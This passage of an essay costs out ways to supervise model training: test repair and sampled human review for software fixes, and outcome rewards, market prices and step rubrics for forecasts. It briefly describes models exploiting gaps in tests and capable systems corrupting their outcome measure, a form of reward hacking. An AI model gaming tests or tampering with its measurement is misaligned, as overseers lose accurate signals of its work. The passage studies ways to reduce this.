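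Models can exploit gaps in the tests, so the money should go first to better tests. Automated repair costs a reported $0.33 per task, so fixing the tests for 1,250 tasks would cost about $400. Training with 16 attempts at each task takes 20,000 attempts. Reviewing everything might halve the number of attempts, as step rewards did for robots.

A cheaper plan is to test every attempt and review a random 5% of those that pass, with a large penalty for any fault the reviewer finds. If half the attempts pass, that means 500 reviews, or $1.25 per attempt on average.

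| Term | Tests only | Tests and 5% review | Review of everything | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $400 | $400 | $400 | Price sourced, number of tasks assumed |
| m | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Assumed |
| a | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Assumed |
| k | $0.02 | $1.27 | $50.02 | Assumed |
| e | 10% | 8% | 4% | Assumed |
| N | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Assumed |
| L | $20 | $20 | $20 | Assumed |
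| Training | $10,800 | $35,800 | $505,600 | |
| Faults | $200,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 | |
| **Total** | **$210,800** | **$195,800** | **$585,600** | |

Sampled review adds $25,000 to the training bill and saves $40,000 in faults. The least certain number is the reduction in the fault rate, which must be at least 1.25 percentage points for sampled review to pay for itself. If the reduction is smaller, tests alone are cheaper. Reviewing everything is cheaper than sampled review only if each fault costs more than about $117.

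An overseer can't cheaply find out whether the fault rate fell by that much. To distinguish 10% from 8.75% at two standard errors takes about 4,350 reviews of each of two finished models. At $50 each, they would cost about $435,000, more than twice the total for either of the cheaper options. It is easier to decide from the cost of a fault:

- At $2 per fault, the rate would have to fall by 12.5 points, which is impossible when it starts at 10%.
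- At $200 per fault, it would have to fall by only 0.125 points, so sampled review is almost certainly worth buying.

Whether 500 reviews can teach the model anything depends on how varied its faults are. If the penalty is twice the level at which a shortcut breaks even, the model needs about 300 attempts that use the same shortcut before the loss can be distinguished from chance. Suppose 10% of the 10,000 passing attempts are faulty. Those 1,000 attempts are enough if they all use one shortcut, but not if they are split evenly among ten.

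Some software can also be formally checked, but at a much higher price than competition proofs. *LARK* (2026) uses Lean to verify AI-written code for graphics processors, with spending limits of $50 to $200 for each piece of code. At those limits, verifying all 20,000 attempts would cost $1 million to $4 million. Verification makes more sense for finished code. If 10% of repairs are faulty and the check catches every fault, a $50 check saves money when a fault would cost more than $500, and a $200 check when it would cost more than $2,000.

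### A long-range forecast

Suppose a government wants a model that can estimate the chance that a vaccine programme will meet its target in ten years. Checking the result will be easy in ten years but is impossible now. Policy advice is even harder to check, because even in ten years nobody will see what the rejected policy would have done.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought in 2022, made this the first part of their case for supervising process. People often trust work before they see its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well. If a long task can be broken into short steps that people understand, an overseer can supply examples and feedback for each step without waiting for the outcome. For a question about iron supplements, the steps might be to clarify the question, find studies, discard the weak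 ones and combine the rest.

The second part of the case was safety. It will eventually be easier for a capable system trained on outcomes to corrupt the measurement than to do the work, while a system with no outcome measure has none to corrupt. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried about lock-in. Training a whole system on one final measure nearly always improves that measure, but the parts lose their separate meanings and are hard to recover. They wanted developers to learn to supervise steps before depending on systems that made such supervision impossible.

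One reader of the post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* objected that complex processes aren't necessarily easier to understand. Someone who knows what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, may predict its failures better than someone who reads thousands of lines of hand-written code, so limited human effort might be better spent on specifying the outcome. Other readers objected that companies would face strong pressure to train for the final measure anyway, and that nobody knows the right process for many tasks.

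The objection about human effort is persuasive for the software repair, where spending $400 on better tests is the best purchase in the example. It is weaker for a ten-year forecast, because specifying an outcome precisely, such as whether the programme will meet its target by 2036, doesn't make the result arrive sooner. The objection that nobody knows the right process is more serious for the forecast, because without results it is hard to tell a good forecasting method from one that only sounds sensible.

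### Training on questions that have already been answered

Developers can get results immediately by using questions that have already resolved and hiding what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 100,000 past questions, of which 10,000 were real and the rest synthetic, together with news articles from before each prediction date. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) let a model search for information itself, on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. If the model gives a probability p and the outcome y is 1 or 0, its reward is:

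1 − (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average squared error of forecasts over many questions, and lower is better. If the reward is one minus the squared error, a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't.

Luck makes this reward noisy. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%. A forecast of 0.6 beats one of 0.7 by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The average difference equals two standard errors only after 384 independent questions. More attempts at the same question don't reduce this noise, because they all share one outcome. If the event happens, the highest forecast in every training group for that question gets the most reward, however reckless it was.

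*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses market prices as a stand-in for the true probability when it doesn't use outcomes. This removes the luck of a single outcome, but it rewards the model for matching the market even when the market is wrong.

The questions also have to be recent. *Do Your Own Research* used only forecast dates after the base model's release, so that the answers couldn't be in its training data. The dates were 7 to 90 days before each question resolved. A ten-year question that resolved this year dates from 2016, and a current model's training data covers the years since. An overseer can train on short forecasts and hope that the skill carries over to long ones.

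### Scoring the reasoning behind a forecast

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, rewarded the steps and ignored the outcome. A judge model scored each stage of the research on how well the forecaster searched, weighed evidence, drew inferences, set probabilities and kept its notes. Each of these five areas had three criteria, each scored from 0 to 2, and the reward was the average share of points earned. A stage with an invented fact or another serious violation received −1 instead.

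On 126 Polymarket questions, the Brier score of the best model trained this way improved from 0.162 to 0.147. Human forecasters scored 0.134. A second version, trained with a different algorithm, reached only 0.160. Chai and colleagues didn't train a version on outcomes for comparison, and all the questions came from a six-day period, so the experiment doesn't show which reward is better for long forecasts.

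Chai and colleagues also examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 questions. Attempts with faulty reasoning were correct about as often as those with sound reasoning. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The faults they looked for may instead have little effect on accuracy, in which case rewarding a model for avoiding them would achieve little. Thirty questions are too few to decide between these explanations.

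Models can at least apply such criteria about as consistently as people. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses rubrics to grade professional reasoning, two experts marking the same answers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. Two of the model judges agreed with the experts slightly more, at about 0.60. This supports using a model to apply a rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric is sound.

The table compares rewarding results on resolved short-range questions with rewarding steps on long-range ones. It assumes that the model gives costly bad advice 20% of the time before training:

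| Term | Results of short forecasts | Steps of long forecasts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $2,000 | $10,000 | Assumed: preparing questions or writing a rubric |
| m | 34,000 | 17,000 | 2,113 questions sourced, 16 attempts each and halving for steps assumed |
| a | $0.50 | $0.50 | Assumed |
| k | Almost nothing | $0.10 | Assumed |
| e | 15% if all the skill carries over | 18% | Assumed |
| N | 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumed |
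| L | $10,000 | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Training | $19,000 | $20,200 | |
| Faults | $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 | |
| **Total** | **$1,519,000** | **$1,820,200** | |

The difference in training cost hardly matters, since a change of about 0.01 percentage points in e outweighs it. The least certain number is t, the share of the improvement that carries over from short forecasts to long ones. The fault rate after training on short forecasts is 20% − 5% × t, and rewarding steps becomes the cheaper choice when t falls below about 0.4.

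Nobody can measure t for ten-year forecasts yet, but an overseer can look for a trend. The overseer could train a model only on questions that resolve in less than 30 days, then compare its improvement on questions that resolve in 30, 60 and 90 days. If most of the benefit is gone by 90 days, little is likely to be left at ten years. The overseer can also use these questions to test the rubric, by checking whether forecasts with higher step scores are more accurate.
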